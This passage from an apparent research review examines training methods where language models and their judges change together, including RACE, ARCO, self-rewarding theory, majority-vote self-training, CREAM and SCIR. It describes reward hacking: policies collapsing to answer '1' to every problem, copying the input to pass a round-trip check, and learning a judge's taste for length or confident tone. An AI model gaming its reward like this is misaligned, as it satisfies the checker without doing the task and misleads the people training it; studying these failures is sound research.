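OnlineRubrics and DR Tulu do not train the model that writes the criteria. *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) introduces RACE, which trains one 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model as both policy and rubric writer. A frozen 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model does the grading.

An earlier method, EvoLM, switches between policy and rubric training every 50 steps. When Chen and colleagues trained a model this way, the share of prompts on which all responses got exactly the same score stayed between 27 and 32% for 800 steps, then reached 44% at step 1,000. RACE instead decides what to train from the scores. The policy writes eight responses to each prompt, and there are three cases:

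- If the scores differ enough, the policy trains on the responses.
- If the scores are nearly equal and the responses are also alike in wording and meaning, RACE skips the prompt.
- If the scores are nearly equal but the responses differ, RACE counts this as a failure of the rubric. It skips the prompt for policy training and stores the highest- and lowest-scoring responses for rubric training.

The last case isn't always a failure. Two different responses can be equally good, as with RewardBench 2's question about naming a colour of the rainbow. A rubric that scores them differently is then worse than one that scores them the same.

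To decide when to switch, RACE measures the share f of prompts in each batch whose scores are high on average and have a standard deviation of at most 0.06. It smooths this share over time:

smoothed share = α × f + (1 − α) × previous smoothed share

Rubric training begins when the smoothed share reaches a threshold, initially 40%. It ends when the average rubric reward over the last five steps is no more than 0.005 above the average over the previous five. RACE also adjusts these thresholds to bring policy phases closer to 25 steps and rubric phases closer to 12. Policy phases averaged 27.0 steps in the first half of training and 21.4 in the second. Chen and colleagues think the policy was saturating its rubrics sooner, though the adjustment itself shortens policy phases that run over 25 steps.

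In the rubric phase, the model writes eight new rubrics for a stored prompt, and the judge rescores the two stored responses under each. If m is the new score of the response that used to rank higher minus the new score of the other, and m_old is the same difference under the old rubric, then

rubric reward = m / max(|m_old|, 0.05), limited to between −1 and 1

If the old rubric gave the two responses 0.90 and 0.80, a new rubric that gives them 0.90 and 0.60 triples the difference and gets the maximum of 1. A rubric that reproduces the old difference also gets 1. A rubric that scores the second response 0.10 higher than the first gets −1, even if the second response is better.

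The reward therefore preserves the old rubric's ranking, even though RACE had already flagged that rubric as inadequate for the prompt. Only about 5% of the stored differences in Chen and colleagues' analysis were close to zero, so few of the rankings were close to arbitrary, but nothing in the loop checks whether they were correct. Only 12% of the rewards were at a limit. By the formula, the other new rubrics separated their pair of responses by less than the old one had, or by less than 0.05. Some narrowing of the gap is expected because RACE picked the two responses for their extreme scores.

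The table gives the policy's average score on eight benchmarks of mathematics, code, reasoning and knowledge, and the judge's average score on RewardBench 2. The same frozen judge applied the rubrics on RewardBench 2 in every row except the last.

| | Policy | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rubrics from untrained Qwen3-8B | 70.1 | 26.2 |
| Fixed rubrics from GPT-4.1 | 71.0 | 36.6 |
| EvoLM | 71.3 | 46.0 |
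| RACE | 73.0 | 49.2 |
| RACE, policy trains on every prompt | 70.8 | 48.7 |
| RACE, rubric training on random prompts | 71.4 | 47.9 |
| RACE, phases of fixed length | 71.3 | 44.3 |
| Skywork reward model, no rubrics | 63.5 | 86.4 |

The right-hand column shows a more encouraging result on RewardBench 2, whose labels come from outside the loop. Better criteria alone raised the frozen judge's score from 26.2, about chance, to 49.2. Part of the rise may be due to formatting, since the share of rubrics that a program could parse grew from 73% to 90% between steps 50 and 700.

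The policy gains 2.9 points over fixed rubrics written by the same untrained model and 2.0 points over fixed rubrics written by GPT-4.1. But without the rule that skips uninformative prompts, RACE reached only 70.8, so better rubrics by themselves added little. Chen and colleagues didn't test the skipping rule with a fixed rubric, so we don't know how much of the gain the rule can produce alone.

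RACE's lead also depends on its settings. Aiming for either shorter phases or half as many skipped prompts lowered its average to 71.4, level with EvoLM. The baseline figures come from earlier reports, while RACE's come from three new runs. The Skywork reward model had by far the best test score but produced the worst policy, as expected from the benchmark studies in the first section.

RACE kept saturation steady but did not eliminate it. All eight responses got the same score on 24.2% of prompts around step 50 and 22.4% around step 700, and in nearly all of these cases every response scored at least 0.8. The average spread of scores shrank slightly, from 0.073 to 0.064.

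### ARCO: criteria for each step of an agent's work

*ARCO* (Tian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies step-by-step scoring to agents that answer questions through several searches. Its rubric model writes three criteria for each action and scores the action on each, from −1 to 1. The step's score is the average of the three. One question in the paper asks for the founding date of the university where Sergei Tokarev was a professor. One criterion for an early search might be whether it targets the right person, and one for the final answer might be whether there is enough evidence.

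The rubric model and the policy learn from the same runs. If a run has T steps with scores s₁ to s_T, and R is 1 when the final answer matches the answer key and 0 otherwise, the rubric model minimises

(s₁ + … + s_T − R)² + λ × KL divergence from its starting version

Suppose a successful run has step scores of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4. The squared error depends only on their sum, 0.7, so it pushes all three up equally. The rubric model can learn which kinds of step deserve credit only by comparing many runs.

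The policy's reward for an action is the sum of the scores from that step onwards, minus the average for steps at the same position. The policy trains only on the answer key for the first few passes through the data, which gives the rubric model time to adapt to the policy's current behaviour.

The KL penalty is meant to keep the rubric model from fitting the outcomes by generating meaningless text that leads to convenient scores. It also limits how much the criteria can change. The squared error updates the network that produces the criteria but doesn't act directly on their wording, so training probably changes the scoring more than the criteria. The criteria differ from step to step mainly because the rubric model's input includes the run so far.

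Tian and colleagues tested ARCO on three sets of 500 questions that require several facts to answer. The table gives the percentage of exactly right answers for a Qwen3 4B and a Llama 3.2 3B policy. The first row shows the better of two methods that train only on the answer key. In the next two rows, a frozen GPT judge scores whole runs, using either a rubric written before training (RaR) or one revised during training (RLER, the method from *DR Tulu*).

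| | HotpotQA, Qwen | HotpotQA, Llama | 2Wiki, Qwen | 2Wiki, Llama | MuSiQue, Qwen | MuSiQue, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer key only | 41.0 | 35.0 | 63.4 | 58.2 | 26.0 | 18.8 |
| Fixed rubric (RaR) | 38.0 | 29.6 | 61.4 | 53.8 | 26.6 | 16.0 |
| Revised rubric (RLER) | 32.2 | 28.8 | 61.0 | 50.0 | 24.4 | 14.6 |
| ARCO | 42.8 | 36.4 | 65.2 | 59.6 | 27.4 | 21.6 |

ARCO leads the best other method by 0.8 to 2.8 points, and with 500 questions each figure has a standard error of around two points. ARCO led in all six comparisons, which is more convincing than any single lead. In the middle rows, RLER, which also revises its rubrics, did worse than the fixed rubric every time. RLER was designed for long answers without an answer key, so these tasks don't suit it, but the result shows that revising rubrics can fail to help.

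On HotpotQA with Qwen, replacing the step-by-step criteria with three fixed ones lowered accuracy from 42.8% to 38.0%, and removing the criteria altogether lowered it to 39.8%. With Llama, the losses were only 1.4 and 1.2 points. Asking for more criteria didn't help, because a rubric model asked for nine still covered only about three themes. A rubric model with 0.6 billion parameters worked as well as one with 4 billion. Tian and colleagues didn't test ARCO without the delay, without the KL penalty or with a frozen rubric model, so we don't know whether its results depended on updating the rubric model alongside the policy.

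The step scores are less reliable for searches than for final answers. A final answer from a successful run outscored one from a failed run 82 to 87% of the time, but for searches this fell to 58 to 65%, where chance is 50%. Tian and colleagues attribute the gap to the loss function, which ties only the sum of the scores to the outcome. The signal is therefore weakest on the early steps, which the answer key alone can't assess and where a step-level judge would be most useful.

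### What ties a new criterion to quality

ARCO protects best against criteria that separate responses for bad reasons, because its scores must add up to a result from an answer key. This works only where answers can be checked. OnlineRubrics keeps the human-written criteria in every score, so a response can't score well by meeting only the added ones. But once all responses meet the human-written criteria, the added ones alone determine which response scores higher, as in the greeting example.

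DR Tulu relies on retrieved evidence. In a check using GPT-4o with web search, 52% of its added criteria were found to require a specific fact, compared with 22% for rubrics written without searching, and all the facts that could be checked were correct. This check helps show whether criteria are true, but a true fact may still be too trivial to require.

RACE has no such outside reference in its loop. Its criteria did become more concrete, and the share containing specific expected values grew from 10% to 18%. For a question about the largest rectangle with a perimeter of 48, for example, the later rubrics require the equations and an area of 144. But the rubric writer has the same weights as the policy and has to work out those values itself, so if the policy makes a systematic mistake, the rubric may well require that mistake.

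Human evidence is scarce. Rezaei and colleagues had people grade responses to 500 prompts from each of their two datasets and compared several language models' grades with theirs. The models ranked a response that met a criterion above one that didn't about 81% of the time on general requests and 77% on expert ones. People graded against only the original human-written criteria, so the comparison doesn't test whether they would have endorsed the ones that o3-mini added. The tests of the policy are somewhat more independent, since they use held-out human rubrics and a different judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro.

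DR Tulu's outside evidence comes from benchmarks with rubrics that people wrote or verified, and from 47 questions about genetic diseases prepared with medical experts. The trained agent clearly beat the untrained model on the medical questions, but that comparison covers the whole training process, so it doesn't show how much the revised rubrics contributed. RACE's eight benchmarks have answer keys, which makes them hard to game, but they don't test the open-ended writing that people use rubrics to score. For ARCO, GPT-4o-mini could tell which of four actions a rubric had been written for in 42 to 55% of cases, compared with 25% by chance. This measures how specific the criteria are, but not whether they are correct.

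None of the four papers tests whether the revised rubric agrees better than the old one with human rankings of the current policy's responses. Such a test would measure live accuracy directly and reveal any criterion that separates responses but ranks them in the wrong order.

Even a good criterion depends on the model that applies it. Shao and colleagues found that the DR Tulu models with the highest training reward weren't always the best on the benchmarks, although reward and benchmark results usually rose together within a run. One explanation they suggest is that the policies learned the preferences of the judge used in training. A rubric can penalise self-praise once someone has noticed it, but a grader that mistakes a confident tone for accuracy will do so under every new accuracy criterion.

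## What a model can learn from its own judgments

RACE's rubric writer shares its weights with the policy, as the judge does in self-rewarding training. It isn't obvious what such a model could learn without outside labels. *Self-Improvement in Language Models* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2024) relates this puzzle to the data-processing inequality, a theorem of information theory which implies that processing data can't add information to it. A model that has never seen a fact can't learn it by scoring its own responses.

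A model can still learn to make better use of what it already knows. Many people who couldn't factor 8,633 in their heads could check that it equals 89 × 97. Similarly, a model may recognise good responses more reliably than it writes them. Training on its own verdicts would then make good responses more common, until the policy's responses are about as good as the judge can recognise. Because one set of weights handles every prompt, what the model learns on one problem can also help it with another.

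### The generation-verification gap

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, measure how much a policy could gain from a judge's verdicts. The judge scores the policy's responses, and the high-scoring ones get more weight. If f(y|x) is the probability that the policy gives response y to prompt x, and w is the weight that the response's score earns, the new probability is proportional to f(y|x) × w. The generation-verification gap is the difference this makes:

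gap = average quality after reweighting − average quality before

For a single prompt, this works out to

gap = covariance of w and quality / average w

so the gap is positive whenever better responses tend to get more weight.

Suppose 60% of a policy's answers to a problem are right, and the judge accepts 90% of the right ones and 40% of the wrong ones. Out of 100 answers, it accepts 54 right and 16 wrong. Filtering raises accuracy from 60% to 77%, so the gap is 17 points. A judge that accepted 70% of both kinds would leave accuracy at 60%, so its gap would be zero. Song and colleagues divide the gap by the room left for improvement, here 40 points, which gives a relative gap of 43%.

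The gap is closely related to live accuracy, because it depends on how the judge rates what the policy writes now. It also roughly equals the improvement that one round of training can produce, if the model learns the reweighted responses accurately.

Song and colleagues tested pretrained models from the Qwen, Llama and Yi families, mostly having each model judge its own responses. On mathematics problems, the smallest models had gaps of zero or less with nearly every judging method. When models reasoned before giving a score out of 10, the relative gap grew steadily with pretraining compute.

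The task matters as well. On factual trivia, all the Qwen2 models had gaps below one point, although the largest answered 41% of the questions correctly. If a model hasn't learned when a treaty was signed, it can't check the date it gave. On small sudoku puzzles, only the largest models benefited, even though checking a finished grid is easier than filling one in. Filtering its answers by its own judgments raised the accuracy of the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2 from 9% to 26%, while the smaller versions had gaps of about zero.

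Across pairings of different models, the gap grew with the size of the judge and shrank with the size of the policy, presumably because a stronger policy's mistakes are harder to spot. When a model judges itself, the judge and the policy change together, so the outcome over several rounds depends on which effect is larger.

Song and colleagues ran such rounds with Qwen1.5 models of 7 to 72 billion parameters on GSM8K. The gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, at a similar rate for every size. Some of the first round's improvement came from fine-tuning teaching the 7- and 14-billion-parameter models to put their answers in the expected format, rather than from judging. Anyone measuring only the policy's accuracy would have credited this improvement to the judge. Current reasoning models might keep a positive gap for longer than these models, which date from 2024 or earlier.

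The earlier example suggests why the gap can close so fast. If the judge made different mistakes each time, a second filter would again accept 90% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones, and accuracy would rise from 77% to 88%. But if the judge makes the same mistakes each time, the first filter leaves only answers it accepts, so the second changes nothing. The first filter also removes the right answers that the judge always rejects. In Song and colleagues' runs, the chance of finding at least one right answer among many attempts did fall over the rounds, even as the typical answer improved.

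### Sharpening

Written verdicts are hard to analyse mathematically, so Huang and colleagues study a simple self-reward, the log-probability that the model assigns to a whole response. Training on this reward shifts probability towards the responses that were already most likely under the model, which they call sharpening. They define a model as sufficiently sharpened if, on at least a fraction 1 − ε of prompts, it assigns a probability of at least 1 − δ to the original model's most likely response.

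A model needs training to produce its own most likely response because it writes one token at a time. Suppose the first word is A with probability 0.6 or B with probability 0.4. A leads to three equally likely endings, so each of those responses has a probability of 0.2. B has only one ending, so that response has a probability of 0.4. A model that always picks the most likely next word starts with A and misses its most likely response. For long responses, finding the most likely one can require an impractical search, although the model can easily compute the probability of any response it is given.

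The difficulty of sharpening depends on how often the original model already produces its favourite response. Huang and colleagues measure this with a coverage coefficient:

C = average over prompts of 1 / (probability of the most likely response)

If that probability is 1% on every prompt, C is 100. They prove that, in the worst case, any method that only samples responses and looks up their probabilities needs a number of samples roughly proportional to C/ε². Generating many responses, keeping the likeliest and fine-tuning on it comes close to this limit. Reinforcement learning that deliberately explores can sometimes use fewer samples.

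Whether the most likely response is a good one still has to be tested, and Huang and colleagues got encouraging results with seven models on six tasks. Choosing the most likely of 50 sampled responses often worked better than picking the most likely word at each step. In mathematics, one small model's correct solutions had noticeably higher probabilities than its wrong ones.

### What happens when the model squares its probabilities

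With log-probability as the reward and a KL penalty of strength β, the best possible policy has a simple form:

new probability ∝ (old probability)^(1 + 1/β)

With β = 1, training squares each probability and rescales the results to add up to one. If the next round uses the new probabilities as both the reward and the reference, training squares and rescales them again.

If a problem has one right response and one wrong one, and the right response starts with a probability of 0.60, the first round raises it to 0.36 / (0.36 + 0.16), or 0.69. The table shows further rounds, and the same loop for a right response that starts at 0.40. The last column gives average accuracy for a model that favours the right response on 70% of its problems and the wrong one on 30%.

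| | Right response favoured | Wrong response favoured | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.60 | 0.40 | 54% |
| Round 1 | 0.69 | 0.31 | 58% |
| Round 2 | 0.84 | 0.16 | 63% |
| Round 3 | 0.96 | 0.04 | 68% |

Average accuracy rises every round and levels off at 70%, the share of problems on which the model's preferred response was right from the start. On the other 30%, the model gets steadily worse. If its preferred response had been right on only 40% of problems, the same loop would reduce accuracy from 48% towards 40%. In both cases, the judge's preferences between responses stay the same throughout.

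Real responses add another problem, since a model can express the same answer in many ways. Suppose the right answer has a total probability of 60%, spread over six phrasings with 10% each, and the wrong answer has two phrasings with 20% each. The right answer falls to 43% after one round of squaring and 16% after two, because each wrong phrasing started out more likely than any single right one.

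### What the 2026 theorem proves

*Why Self-Rewarding Works* extends this analysis to many rounds. In each round, the current model writes n pairs of responses, uses its current log-probabilities as their rewards, and trains on the difference between the two with a DPO-like loss. The theorem assumes that the set of models that training can reach contains the ideal policy for this objective. It also depends on three quantities:

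- c is the lowest probability that the model gives to its favourite response, over all prompts and all rounds.
- γ is the smallest difference in log-probability between the favourite and the runner-up, again over all prompts and rounds.
- κ₀ is Huang and colleagues' coverage coefficient for the initial model.

After T rounds, consider the share of prompts on which the model gives its own favourite response a probability of 1 − δ or less. With high probability, and leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, this share is at most

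1 / (γ × δ × √n) × [1/√c + √κ₀ / (1 + √(n × c))^((T − 1)/2)]

The first term in the brackets stays constant during training. The second contains the effect of the initial model and shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds. If n = 10,000 and c = 0.01, each extra round divides this second term by about 3.3. A companion result shows that a single round can fail badly when κ₀ is large compared with n. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* concludes that repeated rounds overcome a poor starting point.

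The bound gives less support to this conclusion than it seems to. The definition of c includes the initial model, so κ₀ can't be larger than 1/c, and the second term can't exceed the first. Extra rounds can therefore lower the bound by at most half. c is also tiny for long responses. If each token in a 200-token response has a probability of 90%, the whole response has a probability of less than one in a billion. It would then take something like a billion pairs per round for the bound to fall below 100%.

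More importantly, the theorem concerns how much probability the model puts on its most likely response, whether or not that response is right. In one problem in the table, the right response falls from 0.40 to 0.04. This counts as a success under the theorem because the wrong response rises to 0.96. The theorem also requires a weak KL penalty, with β no larger than about 1/√n. At n = 10,000, this means raising probabilities to a power of around 100, which would make the model almost certain of its most likely response in one round.

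The theorem doesn't cover written judgments like those in Yuan and colleagues' self-rewarding method. A judge that works through a problem may find an error in the policy's most common answer and score a rare one higher. The loop can then reverse which answer the model gives more often, which never happens in the squaring example. Written judgments can also reward length or a confident tone in responses that the policy was not especially likely to give. The judge's behaviour isn't guaranteed to stabilise either, as the bias of Wu and colleagues' meta-judge grew.

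Two points from the theory probably apply to language-model judges: training on sampled responses works only if the starting model produces good ones often enough for sampling to find them, and a self-rewarding loop can become stable and confident without becoming more accurate. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* notes that self-rewarding experiments improve quickly and then level off, as its formula predicts. The same pattern would appear if the generation-verification gap closed, so the experiments don't confirm the theorem's explanation.

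### Majority votes as a reward

A model can avoid the problem of different phrasings by counting final answers. In majority-vote training, the policy solves each problem many times, and the most common answer serves as the label. Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues used this method on Qwen2.5-Math-7B in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025). At each step, the policy wrote 32 solutions to each of 16 problems, and a solution earned a reward of 1 if its answer matched the most common one and 0 otherwise. The judge is the policy's own vote, so it changes with every update.

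At first this worked about as well as training on an answer key. Average accuracy on three held-out sets of competition problems roughly doubled with each of three training sets. On the hardest training set, DAPO, which has 17,398 problems, accuracy peaked after about 400 to 600 steps, at about three-quarters of the final accuracy reached by training with an answer key, and then collapsed. The reward and the KL divergence jumped just as accuracy fell, and by step 1,200 the policy answered every problem with some incoherent text and the number 1.

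When every solution ends in 1, they all agree, so the reward is at its maximum. Accuracy is the share of problems whose answer is 1. Shafayat and colleagues plot the reward and accuracy as curves but don't quantify the gap between them. They point out that the reward never depended on correctness, so giving the same answer to every problem maximizes it, and on hard problems this may be easier to learn than the mathematics.

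The collapse is worse than sharpening alone would predict. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that a majority-vote reward drives the probability of the model's most likely answer to a given problem towards 100%, whether that answer is right or wrong. This effect alone would leave accuracy near that of the original majority vote. Something like this happened when Shafayat and colleagues trained on only the 30 problems of the AIME 2024 competition. The policy settled on one answer for nearly every problem, the reward stopped distinguishing between solutions, and accuracy stayed high. They suspect that training on a large set of fresh problems instead keeps changing the policy until it learns a shortcut that works on all of them.

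Updating the judge seems to have contributed to the instability. When the original model produced all the labels in advance, the policy did about as well and did not collapse. Researchers have also tried other fixes.

Other models have shown similar failures. Shafayat and colleagues repeated the experiment with Qwen3-14B-Base, which stayed stable on an easier training set but collapsed on DAPO. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) tested majority votes and self-certainty, which rewards a response for how far the model's next-word probabilities are from uniform. In long training, every model had problems except Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which remained stable on mathematics with majority votes but collapsed after about 200 steps with self-certainty. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) also reports that models improve early and then collapse, and finds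 that training on small datasets prevents the collapse.

Different rewards damage models in different ways. *Co-rewarding* (2025) reports that models that collapsed under majority voting performed about as well as before on coding and general knowledge. The paper suggests that these models had mostly learned to insert an agreed wrong answer at the end, and that their reasoning before it was largely intact. Rewards for certainty instead concentrate probability on a small set of tokens. But majority voting can ruin the reasoning too, since models trained with it produced incoherent text in Shafayat and colleagues' experiments.

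Votes are also noisy before any collapse. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Group-Marginalized Self-Rewarding RL Drives Zero-Label Self-Evolving*, took one right and one wrong response from Qwen3-8B-Base and placed each in 100 different groups of 16. Both received rewards in some groups and penalties in others, depending on the other 15 responses. If a model gives the right answer 60% of the time and the same wrong answer otherwise, a right response in a group of 16 loses the vote about 15% of the time. Wang and colleagues average the reward over many possible groups, which reduces this randomness but doesn't help when the model's most common answer is wrong.

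### When wrong votes cancel out

*Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) is the strongest recent counterexample to the view that a model can only reinforce the answers it already favours. The squaring example treats each problem separately, but a training step combines the updates from a whole batch. Wilson and colleagues found that, at practical batch sizes, a problem's own update accounts for less than 1% of the change in the model's response to that problem. A wrong label therefore does little harm unless the errors on many problems push the weights in the same direction.

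The argument rests on how vectors add. If B contributions have a typical length of s and an average alignment of ρ, where 0 means that they share no direction, then

(length of their sum)² = B × s² × (1 + (B − 1) × ρ)

The sum grows with the square root of B when ρ = 0, but eventually grows in proportion to B when ρ is positive. On problems where the model's majority answer was right, updates from correct labels had an average alignment of about 0.022. By the formula, a batch of 256 such updates has 2.6 times the effect of 256 unrelated ones. The errors from wrong votes were 30 to 60 times less aligned than the correct updates, and about as aligned as errors from a random reward, so they mostly cancel out in a large batch.

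Wilson and colleagues then compared several rewards on the same responses from Qwen3-1.7B-Base. The table shows how often each reward was wrong and the estimated cosine between its average update and the answer key's. A cosine of 1 means the two updates point in the same direction, and a negative cosine means training on that reward would push the model in the wrong direction.

| Reward | Wrong rewards | Cosine |
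|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 7.5% | 1.00 |
| Answer key, with random errors | 20.4% | 1.01 |
| Answer key, with errors that depend on length | 20.4% | 0.29 |
| Answer key, with more errors that depend on length | 31.4% | −0.13 |
| Reward model | – | 0.98 |
| Response length | – | −0.42 |

(The value of 1.01 reflects sampling error.) The second and third rows have the same error rate but very different effects, which helps explain why a judge's accuracy is a weak guide to training results. This is also a problem for language-model judges, because their best-known errors, such as a preference for long responses, apply to every prompt.

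In the main training run, Qwen3-4B-Base improved on problems where its initial majority vote had been wrong. Of the 66 hard held-out problems like this, 13 had a correct majority answer after 20 steps, about three times as many as fresh samples alone would produce. The model could improve on these problems because what it learned on others carried over. It already contained the information it needed, but each problem's own vote was wrong and so couldn't have supplied it.

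The majority vote still improved much less than the single answers it was judging. On MATH-500, the accuracy of a single answer rose by 24 points with majority-vote training and by 26 with the answer key. But the accuracy of the majority among 64 answers rose only from 74.7% to 77.2% with majority-vote training, compared with 84.5% for the answer key. Most of the improvement from majority-vote training came from single answers catching up with the vote, so the model had much less left to gain from voting. Over the same 20 steps, the difference between the average reward and true accuracy grew from 9 to 15 percentage points, while the corresponding difference with the answer key stayed at 9 to 10 points.

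Twenty steps are too few to rule out a later collapse. At 256 problems per step, Wilson and colleagues' policy had trained on 5,120 by the end, while Shafayat and colleagues' policy had trained on at least 6,400 when its accuracy peaked. After step 15 of Wilson and colleagues' run, the randomness of the policy's responses also rose sharply, and the errors from successive steps had begun to add up slightly faster than unrelated errors would. If a policy starts to give the same answer to every problem, its errors are no longer unrelated, and larger batches won't cancel them.

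## Constraints that limit joint drift

Majority-vote training collapsed on hard problems when the judge changed with the policy, but not when the judge stayed frozen. Cooper's policy collapsed with a frozen judge and avoided collapse when the judge was updated. Since neither freezing nor updating the judge is always safe, several methods let the judge change but limit how it changes or how much the policy learns from it.

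### The moving-target problem

Changing the judge during training causes problems for the policy when the judge's ranking of responses changes. If the judge scores short answers higher for 50 steps and detailed ones higher for the next 50, the second 50 steps undo what the policy learned in the first. With GRPO, raising every response's score by one point does no harm, because the policy trains on score differences within a group.

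The errors of a judge that never changes add up, whereas errors in unrelated directions largely cancel out, as with the wrong votes that Wilson and colleagues studied. After 100 steps, a constant error has pushed the policy about ten times as far as an error of the same size that keeps changing direction. Rapid change can therefore make a judge harder to exploit, as may have happened in Cooper, but the useful part of the signal has to keep its direction or it cancels out too.

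### The case for freezing the judge

Kong, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Round-trip Reinforcement Learning*, argue for keeping the judge fixed. They train chemistry models on pairs of opposite tasks, such as predicting the product of a reaction and working out the reactants from the product. The policy does one task, and a frozen copy of the same model judges the output by how easily it could recover the original input. For an input of L tokens,

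reward = (1/L) × log P(input | policy's output) + α × format

The format term is 1 for a valid output and 0 otherwise, and α is large enough that an invalid output should never score higher than a valid one.

Kong and colleagues freeze the judge for two reasons. First, reinforcement learning is sensitive to rewards that change during training, because the changes make it unclear which of the policy's actions deserve credit for a higher score. Second, a frozen judge serves as a control variable. If only the policy changes, the gains must come from learning to satisfy the round-trip test rather than from an interaction between two changing models.

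The second reason is about clean experiments, and a frozen judge does rule out one explanation for the gains. The first is plausible but untested, since the paper doesn't compare the frozen judge with an updated one. The paper describes updating the judge through a moving average or in alternating phases as a promising direction for future work.

The iterative version already alternates to some extent. After each phase, the two tasks swap roles, and both policy and judge restart from the newest model. Performance improved in both directions over four repetitions. The judge's job depends on the reverse task, so this is indirect evidence that the judge improved too. Progress was less steady when the model generated its own training data.

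This judge checks against the original input, but the policy can still exploit that check. When the task is to find the reactants, the policy can copy the product into its answer, which makes the product trivial to recover. The policy found exactly the right reactants 15.7% of the time without the format term and 32.3% of the time when chemistry software checked the format.

Consistency also improved more than correctness. The share of ChemDFM's reactions that passed the round-trip check rose from 54.7% to 82.1%, while its accuracy at predicting products, measured on a different set of reactions, rose from 55.9% to 60.1%.

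### Agreement between successive models

Wang, He and colleagues (2024), in *CREAM*, let the judge change but make the policy learn less when the new judge disagrees with the previous one. They work with models of about 7 billion parameters, which they found too weak to score responses in words. Instead, they use the implicit reward that comes with DPO:

implicit reward = log π_current(y|x) − log π_initial(y|x)

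A response scores highly if training has made it more probable. Each round then has four steps:

1. The current model writes five responses to each prompt.
2. The current model and the one from the previous round each rank them by implicit reward.
3. For each prompt, Kendall's τ measures the agreement. It is the number of pairs that both models put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs.
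4. The average of (τ + 1)/2 over all prompts gives the consistency rate C, which is the share of pairs in the same order. The model trains on its best and worst responses with

loss = C × DPO(best preferred) + (1 − C) × DPO(worst preferred)

If the models agree on eight of the ten pairs for a typical prompt, C is 0.8. The loss then works like an 80% soft label in Constitutional AI, with a target lead of 1.39, except that the confidence comes from agreement between rounds.

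CREAM is meant to make the model learn less from pairs of responses that are close in quality, which successive judges tend to rank differently. But the consistency rate C is a single average for the whole round, so a pair with a clearly better response gets the same soft label as a close one.

The table gives average accuracy on five benchmarks with answer keys. Both self-rewarding methods use the implicit reward. The external judge is a separate reward model that also had access to the benchmarks' training labels.

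| | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, self-rewarding | 80.24 | 80.99 | 80.71 | 79.32 | 75.55 | 68.59 |
| Llama 3, CREAM | 80.24 | 81.72 | 83.37 | 83.65 | 83.08 | 82.73 |
| Llama 3, external judge | 80.24 | 83.09 | 82.12 | – | – | – |
| Llama 2, self-rewarding | 49.35 | 48.00 | 40.08 | – | – | – |
| Llama 2, CREAM | 49.35 | 48.83 | 50.51 | – | – | – |
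| Llama 2, external judge | 49.35 | 58.86 | 59.35 | – | – | – |

CREAM prevented a collapse with both Llama 3 and the weaker Llama 2. Llama 3 gained about three points, but Llama 2 gained only 1.2 in two rounds, while the external judge added ten. The constraint couldn't supply the knowledge that Llama 2 lacked.

Measuring the agreement also mattered less for Llama 2 than for Llama 3. When Wang and colleagues replaced C with a fixed value chosen by search, Llama 2 still reached 49.95 in the second round, so almost any softening of the labels would probably have prevented the collapse. Llama 3 reached 81.29 with a fixed value and 83.37 with the measured rate.

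CREAM's judges from the first and second rounds put 92% of pairs in the same order, compared with 46% under plain self-rewarding. They also ranked more accurately than the baseline's judges, both on RewardBench and on the model's own responses with known correct rankings, though no judge's accuracy exceeded about 70%.

The agreement between the starting model and the first-round model is less clear. It is 73% in the main results but 39% in an appendix, which describes the lower figure as acceptable. When agreement is below 50%, the loss favours the response that the model ranked worst. If training used the 39% figure, the first round taught the model to slightly prefer its worst responses, yet its accuracy rose. That would suggest the ranking carried little information at that stage.

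### Agreement between two judges in one model

A self-rewarding model trained with DPO can judge responses in two ways, by writing out a score and through its implicit reward. *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Zhou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) compared the two in a rerun of Yuan and colleagues' method on Mistral 7B. They disagreed on 50 to 52% of new pairs, about the rate expected by chance, and almost as often on pairs from the round the model had just trained on.

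Their method, Self-Consistent Internal Rewards (SCIR), trains the judges to agree. For each pair of responses, the implicit judge and the written judge each give a probability that the first is better. The consistency loss has two parts:

if the implicit judge is over 70% sure of a winner: KL(written ‖ implicit) + entropy(written)

if the written judge is over 70% sure of a winner: KL(implicit ‖ written) + entropy(implicit)

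In each part, the confident judge is a fixed target for the other. The entropy term rewards certainty because the judges could otherwise agree by always answering 50%. DPO then trains only on pairs where both judges pick the same winner.

Suppose the implicit judge gives response A an 80% chance of being better and the written judge gives it 40%. DPO skips the pair. The implicit judge's confidence in A is high enough to train the written judge towards A, but the written judge's 60% confidence in B is too low to train the implicit judge towards B. If the implicit judge's preference for A came from a wrong label in an earlier round, this training spreads the error to the written judge.

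The table gives Mistral 7B's length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 with different judges.

| | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written scores | 10.65 | 12.58 | 11.37 | 10.74 |
| Implicit reward | 10.66 | 10.43 | 12.52 | 14.15 |
| Skywork reward model | 10.18 | 12.09 | 14.09 | 15.91 |
| SCIR | 10.81 | 14.51 | 18.49 | 24.92 |

The gain is large, and SCIR also raised the instruction-tuned version of Mistral from 22.06 to 35.02. But besides adding the consistency loss, SCIR relabels the pairs at every training step with the latest model, averages four judging prompts, and later penalises long responses. When Zhou and colleagues repeated the third round without the consistency loss, the win rate still rose from 18.49 to 22.69, although the model had already trained with that loss for two rounds.

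The policy's scores on tests with answer keys hardly changed. Accuracy fell from 36.62% to 36.47% on GSM8K and from 59.96% to 59.73% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to a low learning rate and to training prompts unlike those tests. That explanation is reasonable, but the only evidence that the policy improved still comes from GPT-based judges.

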